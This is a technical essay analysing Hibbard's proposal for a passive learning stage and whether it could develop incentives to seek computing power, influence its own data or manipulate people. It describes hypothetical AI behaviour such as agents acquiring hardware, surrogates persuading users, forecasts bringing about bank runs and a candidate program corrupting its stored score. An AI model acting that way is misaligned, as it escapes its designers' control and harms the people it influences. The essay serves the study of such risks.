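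For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent earns 0.3 in each of its first three steps. It spends the fourth step on an upgrade, earning nothing, and then earns 0.6 in each of steps 5 to 8. At step 8, the past value of the upgrade is 4.53. If the agent had kept earning 0.3, every action would have had a value of 3. A short program can account for the improvement by predicting higher scores after an upgrade. However, the agent could misread the record. Step 3 was ordinary work, and its past value is 4.21 only because the upgrade came next. The agent needs a longer and more varied record to tell which action raised its earnings.

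Hibbard (2015) quotes an email from Benja Fallenstein explaining why this method can work with a crude model. If an agent's average score has risen significantly every time it upgraded its hardware, a model much too limited to simulate the real agent might still predict that buying more hardware will raise the score again. An agent can know much less about itself to value a faster computer than to completely redesign itself, which Omohundro argues requires a precise model of its current design.

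Hibbard's own example is chess. In 2013, D. R. Ferreira showed an approximate relationship between how deeply a chess program searches and its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. This makes it possible to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it. Suppose one more level of search adds 100 rating points (an invented figure). Under the Elo formula, the program's expected score against a former equal rises from 0.5 to 0.64 per game, so g is 1.28. If γ is 0.99 per game, the agent will miss up to 24 games to get the extra level, even though it cannot predict which moves the deeper search will find.

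The agent may not need to have upgraded before. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, says it can learn from improvements to other agents, because the preference for short programs favours a single explanation of their upgrades and its own. He compares his design to the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of its actions. If the comparison is right, an agent doesn't need a special component for modelling itself. Any agent that learns how its actions affect its later scores could come to value computing power, provided it has some way of getting more and its experience shows that having more raises its scores.

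In his book, Hibbard proposes teaching this deliberately to an agent in the acting stage. Before letting the agent choose for itself, its designers would force upgrades, damage and protective actions on it so it could learn their effects. But he warns against directly programming the agent to gain resources or protect itself, because it might then take resources from people or disable them as a precaution. It should do these things only when they increase expected utility. That is reassuring only if the utility function properly counts the harm to people.

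### When one side takes everything

Computing power can be much more valuable when agents compete. Hibbard studies this in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* using repeated games of matching pennies. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose heads or tails at the same time. The predictor wins if the choices match, and otherwise the evader wins.

He proves that for any computable limit on an opponent's computing time, there is a predictor that eventually predicts every move of any evader within that limit. The predictor runs all possible evader programs up to a certain length, discards those that don't fit the moves so far, and uses the first one that remains to predict the next move. As the game continues, it considers longer programs. An evader can use the same method against predictors and play the opposite move.

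These players need far more computing power than the universe could supply, so Hibbard also ran experiments with simple programs. Each player had a lookup table that recorded what its opponent had done after various sequences of moves. The table's size represented the player's computing power, growing when the player won a round and shrinking when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the table space and kept it.

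Hibbard's book includes the code, and his comments in it show that the result depends on several details. In the published settings, each player makes a random move about once in a hundred rounds. If random moves are much more frequent, the loser can recover. The monopoly also never develops if total table space grows too quickly. In the published version, a player always makes the same move when its table gives no answer, so a player with no table left is very easy to beat. If it makes a random move instead, it can recover.

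The players in these experiments can't choose to acquire table space, because the rules transfer it automatically after each round. The results therefore show that more computing power can help a player get still more, but not that an agent would set out to get it. Thorstad identified this gap between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. A self-modelling agent could come to pursue table space in this game if it had the option of upgrading, since it could learn from its record that players with bigger tables win more often.

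A player can also protect itself in this game with little computing power, by choosing at random. If it tosses a fair coin, it wins half its rounds on average, however powerful its opponent is, so it doesn't need a bigger table. Orseau and Ring prove a similar result about agents with unreliable memories. Their environment keeps returning the agent's memory to the same state, so a deterministic agent keeps repeating the same action, which the environment doesn't reward. If there are two possible actions, an agent that chooses at random gets the reward half the time.

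For this reason, the version of the self-modelling agent in Hibbard's book can choose its actions at random when it learns that this works better. Even without this option, he writes, the agent might find a source of random values in the environment and keep the values secret from other agents. Randomness reduces the agent's need for computing power but gives it a reason to protect its random values.

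### What has to be absent

A stage can come to value computing power even if its model leaves out the computer that runs it, because Fallenstein's example requires only a pattern in the scores. Leaving the computer out would also conflict with the purpose of Hibbard's learning stage, since an accurate model of the world should include data centres and the fact that AI systems work better with more hardware.

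The self-modelling agent finds λ(h′) by ranking programs by how well they explain a record, which is also how the learning stage finds its model. The top-ranked program may well predict that an upgrade will double the agent's score, but this prediction leads to an upgrade only because the agent then ranks its possible actions by predicted value and takes the best one. This suggests checking a design for that action-ranking step. An engineer who checked only for the planning rule's branching tree of futures would miss the danger in this agent, because it doesn't look ahead beyond the next action.

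The stage must not be able to make a choice that changes its computing power and thereby raises the score that guides that choice. Causal diagrams can be used to test for this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In one example, a system chooses posts to show to a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the number of clicks, which the system maximises. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

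*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states the general rule for diagrams with a single decision. An incentive to control a variable is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives from intentions, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. But it shows that intentionally causing an outcome requires the same kind of path.

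When an agent chooses actions, an action can affect its computing power and, through that, its later utility. This causal path makes an incentive to gain computing power possible but not certain. For example, with a discount factor γ of 0.5, the path exists, but the agent still won't give up a step to double its output.

Hibbard's learning stage decides which program to report. A report might persuade engineers to buy more computers, so there may be an arrow from the report to computing power. But no arrow leads from computing power to the score P(h₀ | q)φ(q), which depends only on the program and a record that is already complete, so the stage can't raise a report's score by using the report to get a faster machine.

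The test is less reassuring when applied to the search for the best program. More computing power doesn't change any program's score, but it may allow the stage to find a program with a higher one. A stage that runs a fixed loop through the candidates on a fixed machine has no reason to seek computing power, because it has nothing to decide. However, trying every candidate would take far too much computation, so a practical search has to solve Demski's small control problem of choosing what to try next.

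Suppose a procedure makes these choices to find the highest score it can before a deadline, and one of its options is to take over a second machine. This creates a path from its choices, through computing power, to the best score it finds. As in the deadline example, the second machine lets it try more candidates if taking the machine over uses less than half the remaining time. To close this path, the designers must either remove such options or ensure that the procedure doesn't choose its steps by their effect on the final result. A subagent with its own criterion could also form during the search and open another path.

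The people who run the stage can also reopen the path. They might score its model on next year's observations instead of a completed record, or build several versions and keep whichever performs best over a year of use. In the second case, even if each version only ranked models against old data, they would tend to keep any versions that happened to obtain more computing power and performed better as a result, just as the best initial program in the Game of Life example is one that avoids gliders. A diagram of a single run of the stage would have no arrow for this selection.

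## Specifying the learning stage and proving that it does nothing else

Hibbard's claim that the learning stage takes no unintended instrumental actions depends on exactly what the stage computes. In the 2012 paper, he gives it a single formula. The stage, π₆, receives a finished record h₀, in which surrogate agents have supplied the actions, and reports the program

λ(h₀) = argmax over q of P(h₀ | q) × 4^(−|q|)

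where |q| is the length of the program in bits. This is the ranking of models with a definite prior filled in, under which each extra bit divides a program's weight by four. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem: the probability of a program given the record is P(h₀ | q) times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the record. That last number is the same for every program, so the stage can leave it out without changing the ranking.

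### Fit against length

Suppose a record contains ten observations, eight of them 1s, and there are only two candidate programs. One treats each observation as the toss of a fair coin and is 4 bits long. The other produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and is 6 bits long, because it has to specify the bias. (Real programs would be far longer.) The fair coin gives the record a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, and multiplying this by 4⁻⁴ gives a score of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The biased coin gives it a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, and multiplying this by 4⁻⁶ gives a score of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The biased coin makes the record almost seven times as probable, but its two extra bits reduce its score by a factor of 16, so the stage reports the fair coin.

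After 20 observations, 16 of them 1s, the biased coin fits the data 47 times as well as the fair coin. Its extra bits still lower its score by only a factor of 16, so it now has the higher score, 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ against 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. Both scores have fallen because any particular long record is improbable, but only their relative size matters.

The prior uses powers of 4 to keep the total weight finite. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) used the same formula with a prior of 2^(−|q|). There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so under that prior the strings of each length have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite, which means the weights can't be probabilities. With 4^(−|q|), the strings of length n have a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the totals for all lengths from one bit upwards add up to 1. In his book, Hibbard goes back to 2^(−|q|) but requires a "prefix-free" language,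 in which no complete program is the beginning of another. This leaves few enough programs for the weights to add up to at most 1.

The prior can decide which model the stage reports:

| Record | Prior | Score of the fair coin (4 bits) | Score of the biased coin (6 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ones in 10 | 4^(−\|q\|) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 ones in 10 | 2^(−\|q\|) | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
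| 16 ones in 20 | 4^(−\|q\|) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 16 ones in 20 | 2^(−\|q\|) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Under the book's prior, the biased coin wins after only ten observations. This assumes that the programs keep their lengths, although a prefix-free language would probably make them longer. Each prior does better in one case. If the coin has a bias of 0.8, the stage selects the biased coin after ten observations 38% of the time with the 2012 prior and 68% with the book's. If the coin is fair, the stage wrongly selects the biased one about 1% of the time with the 2012 prior and 5% with the book's.

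The choice of programming language matters in the same way. Hibbard suggests helping the search by giving the language built-in functions for known physical, biological, economic and social processes. A call to such a function adds to a program's length, but the function's definition does not. If the language had a built-in biased coin that shortened the second program to 4 bits, that program's score after ten observations would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, easily the highest even with the 2012 prior. The designers therefore influence the report before the stage receives any data.

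Most useful models, unlike coins, have memory, which makes them more work to score. In an example from Hibbard's book, a program has two internal states and the record shows only its outputs, which were 1, 0 and 1 in response to the actions a, a and b. Two sequences of internal states could have produced these outputs. One has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 and the other 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, so P(h | q) is their sum, 0.224. To score a program, the stage has to account for every hidden sequence consistent with the record. For a model of a town, the hidden states would presumably include what the inhabitants were thinking.

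### A search that ends

Hibbard proves that the stage can finish comparing programs even though there are infinitely many of them. The proof uses a lookup table, a program that stores the recorded observations and plays them back. It reproduces the record with certainty, so P(h₀ | q) is 1, and if the table is n bits long, its score is 4⁻ⁿ. Any program longer than n bits has a weight below 4⁻ⁿ, and since P(h₀ | q) can't exceed 1, it scores less than the table. The stage can therefore ignore every program longer than n bits and check the finitely many that remain one by one.

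For ten observations that are each 0 or 1, the table might need 14 bits, ten for the observations and four for the instruction to play them back. There are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 strings of up to 14 bits, counting the empty one, and many of them won't be valid programs. A computer could check them almost instantly. But each extra bit roughly doubles the number, so 20 observations with a 24-bit table would mean about 34 million strings. For 100 observations there would be about 4 × 10³¹, and a machine that checked a billion billion every second would need more than a million years to check them all.

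The stage can often lower the length limit as it searches. In the first coin example, the fair coin scores 4⁻⁹ (about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶), so once the stage has tried it, the stage can ignore every string longer than 9 bits, which leaves 1,023. This helps only when a short program fits well, and no short program will fit a long record of human society. Hibbard accepts that the exhaustive search is impractical because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the record. He values it as a theoretical framework that is finitely computable, unlike Hutter's AIXI.

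The proof also requires that the stage can finish scoring each program. An arbitrary program might run forever, and no general method can detect this in advance. In 2012, Hibbard avoided the problem by allowing only programs with a finite memory. In the book, he specifies a language with fixed array sizes, no functions that call themselves, and only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin. Programs in this language can make random choices, but they always stop.

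The stage also discards information by reporting only one program. After the first ten observations, the fair coin has 70% of the combined score and the biased coin 30%. A mixture of the two would give the next observation a 59% chance of being a 1, whereas the reported model gives it 50%. Hibbard's book includes a formula for a mixture of all programs. It involves an infinite sum, so the stage couldn't compute it exactly, but it could approximate it to any desired precision in finite time.

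The most probable program may not be the true one either. Hibbard proves that, in a prefix-free language, the chance of a given rival outscoring the true program is at most the rival's prior weight divided by the true program's. A rival ten bits longer therefore has less than one chance in a thousand, however long the record is. But this bound gives no protection against a shorter rival. Some environments also pass through certain states only once, at the start, and an unlucky start can then mislead the learning stage permanently. Hibbard argues that the reported model and the true one will behave very similarly, given a long enough record, if the environment keeps returning to the same set of states however it started. He describes any convergence on the true model of our universe as "purely theoretical".

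### The proof about actions

Hibbard's main proposition is that π₆ will report λ(h₀) accurately and "will not make any other, unintended instrumental actions". He first notes that actions, utility and predictions all belong to the equations of the planning rule, which π₆ doesn't contain. But he grants that π₆ still acts somewhat like an agent, because the score P(h₀ | q) × 4^(−|q|) serves as an implicit utility function and reporting the winning program is an implicit action. The proof therefore has to show that π₆ couldn't score higher on this implicit utility function by reporting something else.

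The score depends only on h₀ and q. The record h₀ is complete before the search begins, and the report comes after the search, so it can't change h₀. Hibbard concludes that the only way for π₆ to maximise its score is to compute and report the most accurate model. He considers the objection that h₀ may well contain enough information to predict how people plan to use the model, and that an agent that made this prediction might adjust its report accordingly. He replies that π₆ makes no predictions, so it won't predict any effects of its report.

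If reporting the biased coin after ten observations would persuade the engineers to buy a bigger computer, an agent using the planning rule might report it for that reason. But π₆ compares two scores, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, that no report can alter, so it still reports the fair coin.

The proof combines an argument from the definition of π₆ with an argument about incentives. The first is that π₆ takes no other actions because its formula contains nothing that selects them. This is true of the formula, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular machine carries out the formula and nothing more. The argument about incentives is more robust, because even if some part of the machine chose its reports to get the highest possible score, it would gain nothing from a false one.

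However, the argument about incentives covers only the choice of report. Hibbard has to rely on the definition for choices about how to search, such as taking over a second machine to beat a deadline. An exhaustive search through a fixed list does satisfy that definition.

"Accurately" here also means only that π₆ reports the program with the highest score, whether or not that program is true. When the coin has a bias of 0.8 and the record has ten observations, the stage wrongly reports a fair coin 62% of the time, and the proposition holds in those cases too.

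### The 2012 and 2015 versions

In the 2015 edition of his book, Hibbard repeats the proposition for the same stage, now called π_model, with the new prior and the more precisely specified language. The proof follows the same steps, except that he now concludes that the stage can't increase its score by reporting an inaccurate model, where before he concluded that it can maximise its score only by computing and reporting the most accurate one. The new conclusion is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that the stage will find the best model. Even if the stage stopped its search halfway, it couldn't increase its score by misreporting the result.

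In the text around the proof, however, Hibbard goes further and writes that a first-stage agent of this kind "cannot pose any danger to humans". The proposition doesn't establish this, because it concerns only what the stage does. People could still come to harm if somebody misused an accurate model or trusted a poor one.

Hibbard also discusses limited resources much more in the book. In 2012, he remarked only that it would be useful to find computationally feasible versions of his definitions. By 2015, he stated that an agent inside a finite universe won't have the resources to compute formulas like the one for λ(h₀), and he devoted much of a chapter to agents that have to approximate. But he didn't revise the proof to allow for a learning stage that approximates.

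### What the proof leaves unstated

Hibbard (2019) recalls in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that his 2012 paper won a prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, but had since been "largely forgotten". Applying the 2012 proof to a real machine requires several premises that Hibbard doesn't state. Bengio and colleagues make some of these premises explicit requirements in their argument for the safety of a different kind of predictor.

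One is that the stage runs only once. The proof relies on the record coming first, then the search, then the report. But Hibbard wants the acting stage to use the same formula again, perhaps at every time step, with h₀ replaced by the history so far. By then the history will include the effects of earlier models. The effects of a run's own report still play no part in how that run ranks programs, because the formula contains no term for later scores. The problem arises when anything compares results across runs, such as when engineers keep whichever version has performed best in use.

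Bengio and colleagues allow repeated training but restrict it. Observations made after a predictor's release can go into a larger dataset for a later training run, but they can't affect the run that produced the predictor. They also forbid choosing between versions by any rule that depends on the consequences of releasing them. Hibbard's proof has no corresponding condition, since he doesn't consider who might choose between versions of the stage.

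Earlier reports can shape the record even if the learning stage runs only once. Suppose a prototype published traffic forecasts for a year and the record covers that year. Drivers reacted to the forecasts, so a model that fits the record well describes traffic in a city where forecasts are published. The new stage still has no incentive to mislead anyone, because its own report can't alter the record. But it will reproduce any distortion the prototype introduced as faithfully as it reproduces the rest of the data.

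The proof also assumes that the hardware finds the exact maximum. Hibbard himself says no machine could do this for a record of the size he has in mind. A real stage would have to stop early or search selectively, and would then report the best program it had found. Part of the proof still holds in that case. No candidate's score depends on the report, so the stage still has no reason to prefer a lower-scoring program to a higher-scoring one. But the result now depends on which candidates the stage tried, and some procedure has to choose them. If that procedure learns which candidates are worth trying, the argument from definition no longer applies in its original form, because the stage now does something that the formula doesn't describe.

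Bengio and colleagues prove a symmetry result for predictors that compute exact Bayesian probabilities from a fixed dataset. They consider ways of relabelling future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If the question and the background information are both relabelled in this way, the predictor's answer doesn't change. It therefore can't favour one of two futures that are equivalent under its prior and data. Like Hibbard's, their proof relies on the data belonging entirely to the past. But a predictor that only approximates these probabilities can make errors that favour one such future over the other, and Bengio and colleagues expect that it will almost certainly lack the symmetry when training begins. They therefore require the training process to have the symmetry instead, and concede that this is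 difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

Ordinary hardware faults are less worrying in one respect, because nothing selects them for their effects. A stray error in a stored score might still make the stage report the wrong program. Engineers could catch many such errors by recalculating the winner's score on a second machine, which takes far less work than searching through all the programs. This would confirm the winner's score, but it wouldn't show whether another program should have scored higher.

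### Scoring without side effects

In the mathematics, scoring a program only produces a number, but on a computer it means running some version of the program's code, which could affect the machine. Suppose that, because of a software flaw, a 14-bit program writes outside its own area of memory and replaces its stored score with 1. The stage then ranks it above every other program, although its correct score can't exceed 4⁻¹⁴, about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

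Such a flaw matters even if hardly any programs would trigger it. An exhaustive search runs every program up to the length limit, so if even one of them can corrupt its own score in this way, the search will report it as the winner. This requires no planning and no model of the computer, but it would still closely resemble an unintended instrumental action, since the stage would select the program because it interferes with the machine.

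The restricted language in Hibbard's book would help here because, if the size of every array is known in advance, the software that runs the candidates can check that each one stays within its own memory. Designers could also keep the scores and the record on a separate machine that the candidates can't write to, and recalculate the winner's score with independently written software. Hibbard discusses environments that alter an agent's memory when he turns to agents embedded in the world, but his proof for the learning stage takes the stored record as given.

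Scoring has other physical effects. Long calculations use electricity and produce heat, and somebody watching the power supply might learn something about the candidate programs. These side effects don't change any program's score, so the stage has no tendency to select programs that produce more of them.

### Choices that the criterion does not settle

Hibbard writes as though the formula always picks out one program, but several programs can tie for the highest score. Suppose the two 0s in the record of ten observations came at steps 5 and 10. A 9-bit program that produces a 0 at every fifth step and a 1 at all others would fit perfectly and score 4⁻⁹, the same as the fair coin. But this program gives a 100% chance that the next observation will be a 1, while the fair coin gives it a 50% chance.

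The argument about incentives doesn't cover this case, because the stage could report either program without lowering its score. If it picks the first program alphabetically, the choice is harmless. But if the designers add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the more useful report, they bring back a choice based on consequences, even though the stage still maximises its original criterion perfectly. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem when several predictions would each come true if released. They let the software around the predictor choose between them, but only by explicit criteria that people have audited.

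Somebody could also bias the prior by choosing a language in which a commercially convenient model is short. The stage would then favour that model while following its formula exactly. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to steer what happens after release. They treat deliberate manipulation of either as a separate problem that their guarantees don't cover. Hibbard's proof needs the same assumption to reassure anybody outside the team that built the stage.

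### Whether the stage makes predictions

The last step of Hibbard's proof, that π₆ makes no predictions, is the hardest to accept as it stands. To score a program, the stage computes the probability that the program assigns to each observation in the record, given what came before it. In the first coin example, it multiplies ten such probabilities. Each is a prediction, although the outcome is already in the record.

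Even if these are only predictions about the past, a good model of people has to include their expectations. Suppose the record shows an investor buying shares in a delivery company because she thinks the stage's report will cut the company's costs. A program that explains her purchase well may need to represent what she expects the report to do, and it may work this out by calculating what the report probably would do. The machine would then contain a forecast of the report's effects while the stage was still scoring candidates. The forecast could even help a program to win, because the purchase is part of the record.

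The forecast raises the program's score by making the investor's purchase less surprising. A forecast of disaster for the delivery company would give the program the same score if it explained the purchase equally well. The program's ranking doesn't depend on whether the forecast outcome would be good for the stage or for anyone else.

Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction. They require their predictor to be able to estimate what would probably happen if it released a particular answer, such as a price forecast that might move the market. But when training uses such estimates, it must not pass any correction back to the predictor through the hypothetical answer.

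Hibbard can accept the same distinction and keep his conclusion. If the score depends only on a finished record and a program, forecasting the report's effects doesn't make them a reason to produce the report. The argument about incentives therefore doesn't need the claim that π₆ makes no predictions, which is false if taken literally. The claim would be needed only if something inside the machine, such as a subagent within a candidate program, could act on a forecast. Even then it would give no protection, because the forecast could already be inside the machine.

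## Getting data that the learning stage cannot influence

Hibbard's proof requires a finished record. Surrogate agents supply the actions in that record so that the learning stage doesn't have to act. In his book, Hibbard gives each person one surrogate, which communicates with that person through language and images and has no contact with the other surrogates. The designers decide how long the learning stage observes these interactions.

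Hibbard argues that the surrogates are safe because each talks to only one person and they share no central server, so none can develop a model of human society. He contrasts them with the talking electronic companions that an imaginary company, Omniscience, supplies to everybody. The company's central server combines what the companions learn into a detailed model of society, so it can predict how ideas spread and who influences whom. If told to maximise profits, the server may commit any harmful act whose legal consequences it can avoid.

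This limits what a surrogate can do, but it doesn't remove the reasons for unintended instrumental actions. In the switch example, the agent had to persuade only one operator. If a surrogate uses the planning rule and earns utility from each conversation, it may need to persuade only the person it is talking to. A million identical surrogates could also influence a million people in the same direction without communicating, since copies of a program tend to respond alike to similar situations. And if the designers updated all the surrogates from their pooled conversations, they would recreate Omniscience's server.

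A surrogate that followed a fixed script would be safer, because it would not choose actions to keep itself running. But the record would contain fewer of the actions a capable agent might take, and the learned model would have to extrapolate the effects of the rest.

### What watching leaves out

Even a large record can mislead a learning stage that only observes. Suppose the surrogates can see the sky and advise people to take umbrellas whenever there are clouds. The record contains the advice and the weather that follows, but not the clouds. It rains 80% of the time when they give this advice and 10% of the time when they don't. A program that treats the advice as a cause of rain fits this record very well.

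The program that credits the advice also fits the record better than the true program, in which advice has no effect on the weather. If clouds are present half the time, the true program can only give rain a 45% chance every day. Over 100 typical days, the program that credits the advice makes the record about 900 billion times as probable. With the 2012 prior, the stage would choose it even if it were 19 bits longer than the true program. A longer record would increase its lead, whereas in the coin examples more data helped the stage find the right program.

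The winning program is right about the days it was fitted to, because the advice was a good sign of rain on those days. Its predictions fail when somebody changes how the advice is given. An acting stage designed to bring about a dry weekend might stop recommending umbrellas because the program predicts that this would lower the chance of rain to 10%. The chance would stay at 45%, and more people would get wet.

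If the surrogates instead toss a coin to decide what to advise, clouds are equally common on days with and without the advice. Rain then follows 45% of the time either way, and the false program loses its advantage. But the coin also makes the advice worse. It rains on someone who wasn't advised to take an umbrella on 22.5% of days, compared with 5% when the surrogates go by the clouds. For medical advice, the equivalent harm could be unacceptable.

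The surrogates could use the coin on only one day in five, but the record would have to show which days those were. Otherwise, rain would still follow on 73% of days with the advice and 17% of days without it. Recording the clouds wouldn't be enough if the surrogates recommended umbrellas on every cloudy day and no others, because the record would then contain no cloudy day without the advice. A program in which clouds cause rain would fit the record as well as one in which the advice causes rain, and the choice between them would depend on the prior.

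Researchers who train machines to imitate experts face the same problem. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the expert knows something about the world that the imitator can't see. The paper's practical algorithm infers the missing information from data that the imitator gathers by exploring, which Hibbard's learning stage is not allowed to do. The paper also shows that recorded data can be enough, but only under strong assumptions.

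*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden causes that the expert can see, such as the clouds, from those that the expert cannot see either. Damp air that disturbed a surrogate's sensors and also brought rain would be a cause of the second kind. The thesis handles this second kind by using earlier parts of the record as "instrumental variables", which change an action but affect the result only through that action. The surrogate's coin is an especially clean instrumental variable because the weather does not affect how it lands.

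Randomised advice gives the right answer only for the climate in which the surrogates worked. Where it is cloudy a tenth of the time, rain would follow 17% of the time instead of 45%. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that such a change in the hidden causes can lead to catastrophic policies and make imitation impossible.

A more cautious learning stage could report its uncertainty about what isn't in its data. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) keeps a set of world models compatible with the data, and outperformed standard methods on simulated and real tasks, mostly modelled on medicine. In the umbrella case, such a set would include both a world where advice causes rain and one where it doesn't. Hibbard's stage outputs a single program, so its users wouldn't learn that the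 data fit both possibilities. However, modelling many worlds may need too much computation for large problems.

Designers may therefore want to let the learning stage choose its own experiments, since it has the best information about where its models disagree. But choosing an experiment is an action, and if the stage chose experiments to raise its later score, it could favour those with predictable results or those that made people easier to predict. Designers can avoid this by fixing the schedule of coin tosses before the record begins.

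### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The stage's reports can also influence its data. Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and the announcement makes its actual probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The event might be a bank run, which becomes more likely when customers expect it. The forecaster's error is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

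| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A forecaster that refits its prediction to the latest data will settle at 0.5. If it starts by announcing 0.1, the event happens 18% of the time, so the forecaster next announces 0.18. The event then happens 24.4% of the time. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth in each round. The final forecast is accurate in the sense that the event happens as often as announced. But it has the highest expected error of any announcement, because an event with an even chance of happening is the hardest to predict.

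If the forecaster instead accounts for the effect of its announcement and minimises its expected error, it announces 0 or 1. Both are slightly inaccurate, but both reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.1. The forecaster's choice determines whether the event will probably happen, but its criterion ignores whether the event is good or bad. The two announcements tie here, but if the formula were 0.12 + 0.8p, announcing 1 would have an error of 0.08 and announcing 0 an error of 0.12, so the forecaster would announce 1 and bring about the bank run.

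*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave these two kinds of solution their usual names. A prediction is "performatively stable" if refitting it to the data it produces leaves it unchanged, and "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest expected error after allowing for its own effect on the data. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

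Repeated refitting provably converges on a stable prediction if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, suppose that when a traffic jam is forecast with probability p, drivers respond so that its actual probability becomes 1 − p. A forecaster that starts at 0.1 and refits to the resulting data will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

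Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal predictions can be close together, but even a weak influence of the prediction on the outcome usually makes them differ. If we put invented numbers into their biased coin example, the stable forecast is 72.2% and the optimal forecast is 75%, although the event happens only 72.5% of the time when the forecast is 75%. Exaggerating the forecast reduces the expected squared error by less than 0.001, but a procedure that takes the forecast's effect on the event into account when optimising will still do it.

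If the users of Hibbard's learning stage publish its model, collect a new record and run the stage again, they are refitting, which in the bank example would move the announced figure towards 0.5. If they instead run three versions that announce 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in similar towns and keep the one with the lowest error, they will probably keep 0.1 or 0.9. This can happen even if none of the versions looks ahead, because the users do the optimising when they choose between them.

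Refitting can also do harm. It raised the frequency of bank runs from 18% to 50%, even though no part of the procedure favoured bank runs. Users may not notice such a change if they never learn what would have happened otherwise. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect from a stream of data whether a system's predictions are affecting what happens later.

### Testing for an incentive

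The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues help distinguish an incentive to cause bank runs from a tendency to cause them by accident. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable when its decision can affect its utility through that variable. To test for this incentive, the researchers compare the expected utility of an optimal decision with what it would be if that variable alone responded as though the agent had decided differently.

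Suppose the forecaster has announced 1, so its expected error is 0.1. If the bank's customers instead reacted as though it had announced 0, but the score were still calculated for an announcement of 1, the event would happen only 10% of the time and the expected error would rise to 0.9. The forecaster's score therefore depends on how its announcement affects the customers, so it has an instrumental control incentive. We can see from the diagram alone that such an incentive is possible, because a path of arrows runs from the announcement through the event to the score.

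If the score comes from last year's bank runs, there is no arrow from the announcement to the event. Customers may still react to the announcement, but too late to affect the score. The error would be the same if they reacted as though the forecaster had announced something else, so the forecaster has no incentive to influence their reaction.

They also define a weaker property, "value of control", which a variable has if the agent would do better if it could set that variable. Hibbard's finished record has this property. If the learning stage could replace the record with an unbroken string of 1s, a very short program would fit it perfectly and get a very high score. The stage lacks an incentive to change the record only because no arrow leads from its choices to the record. A software fault that let the search write to the stored data would add that arrow.

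A diagram can therefore mislead by leaving out an arrow. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that diagrams often only approximate reality and gives the example of a player who made Super Mario run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. A diagram of that game would ordinarily have no arrow from the controller to the program.

Everitt and colleagues note two other limits of the test: it doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and somebody has to know the causal relationships to apply it. The test also ignores side effects. The repeatedly refitted forecaster passes in every round, because each round uses data that is already complete, yet bank runs become more common.

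Designers can sometimes remove an incentive by changing what the system maximises. For a system that selects posts for users, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then does not increase the system's reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If its training data came from users whom earlier posts had influenced, its predictions would reflect their changed opinions.

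### Incentives that training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners exploit their influence on their own data. The paper calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can "reveal" a hidden incentive even if the measure of performance stays the same.

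In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. This adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but lowers the error later. A learner fails the test if it accepts this trade.

With ordinary training, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, the learners passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each still learned only from its present error, but the outer procedure kept copying those that had made their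 own future easier to predict.

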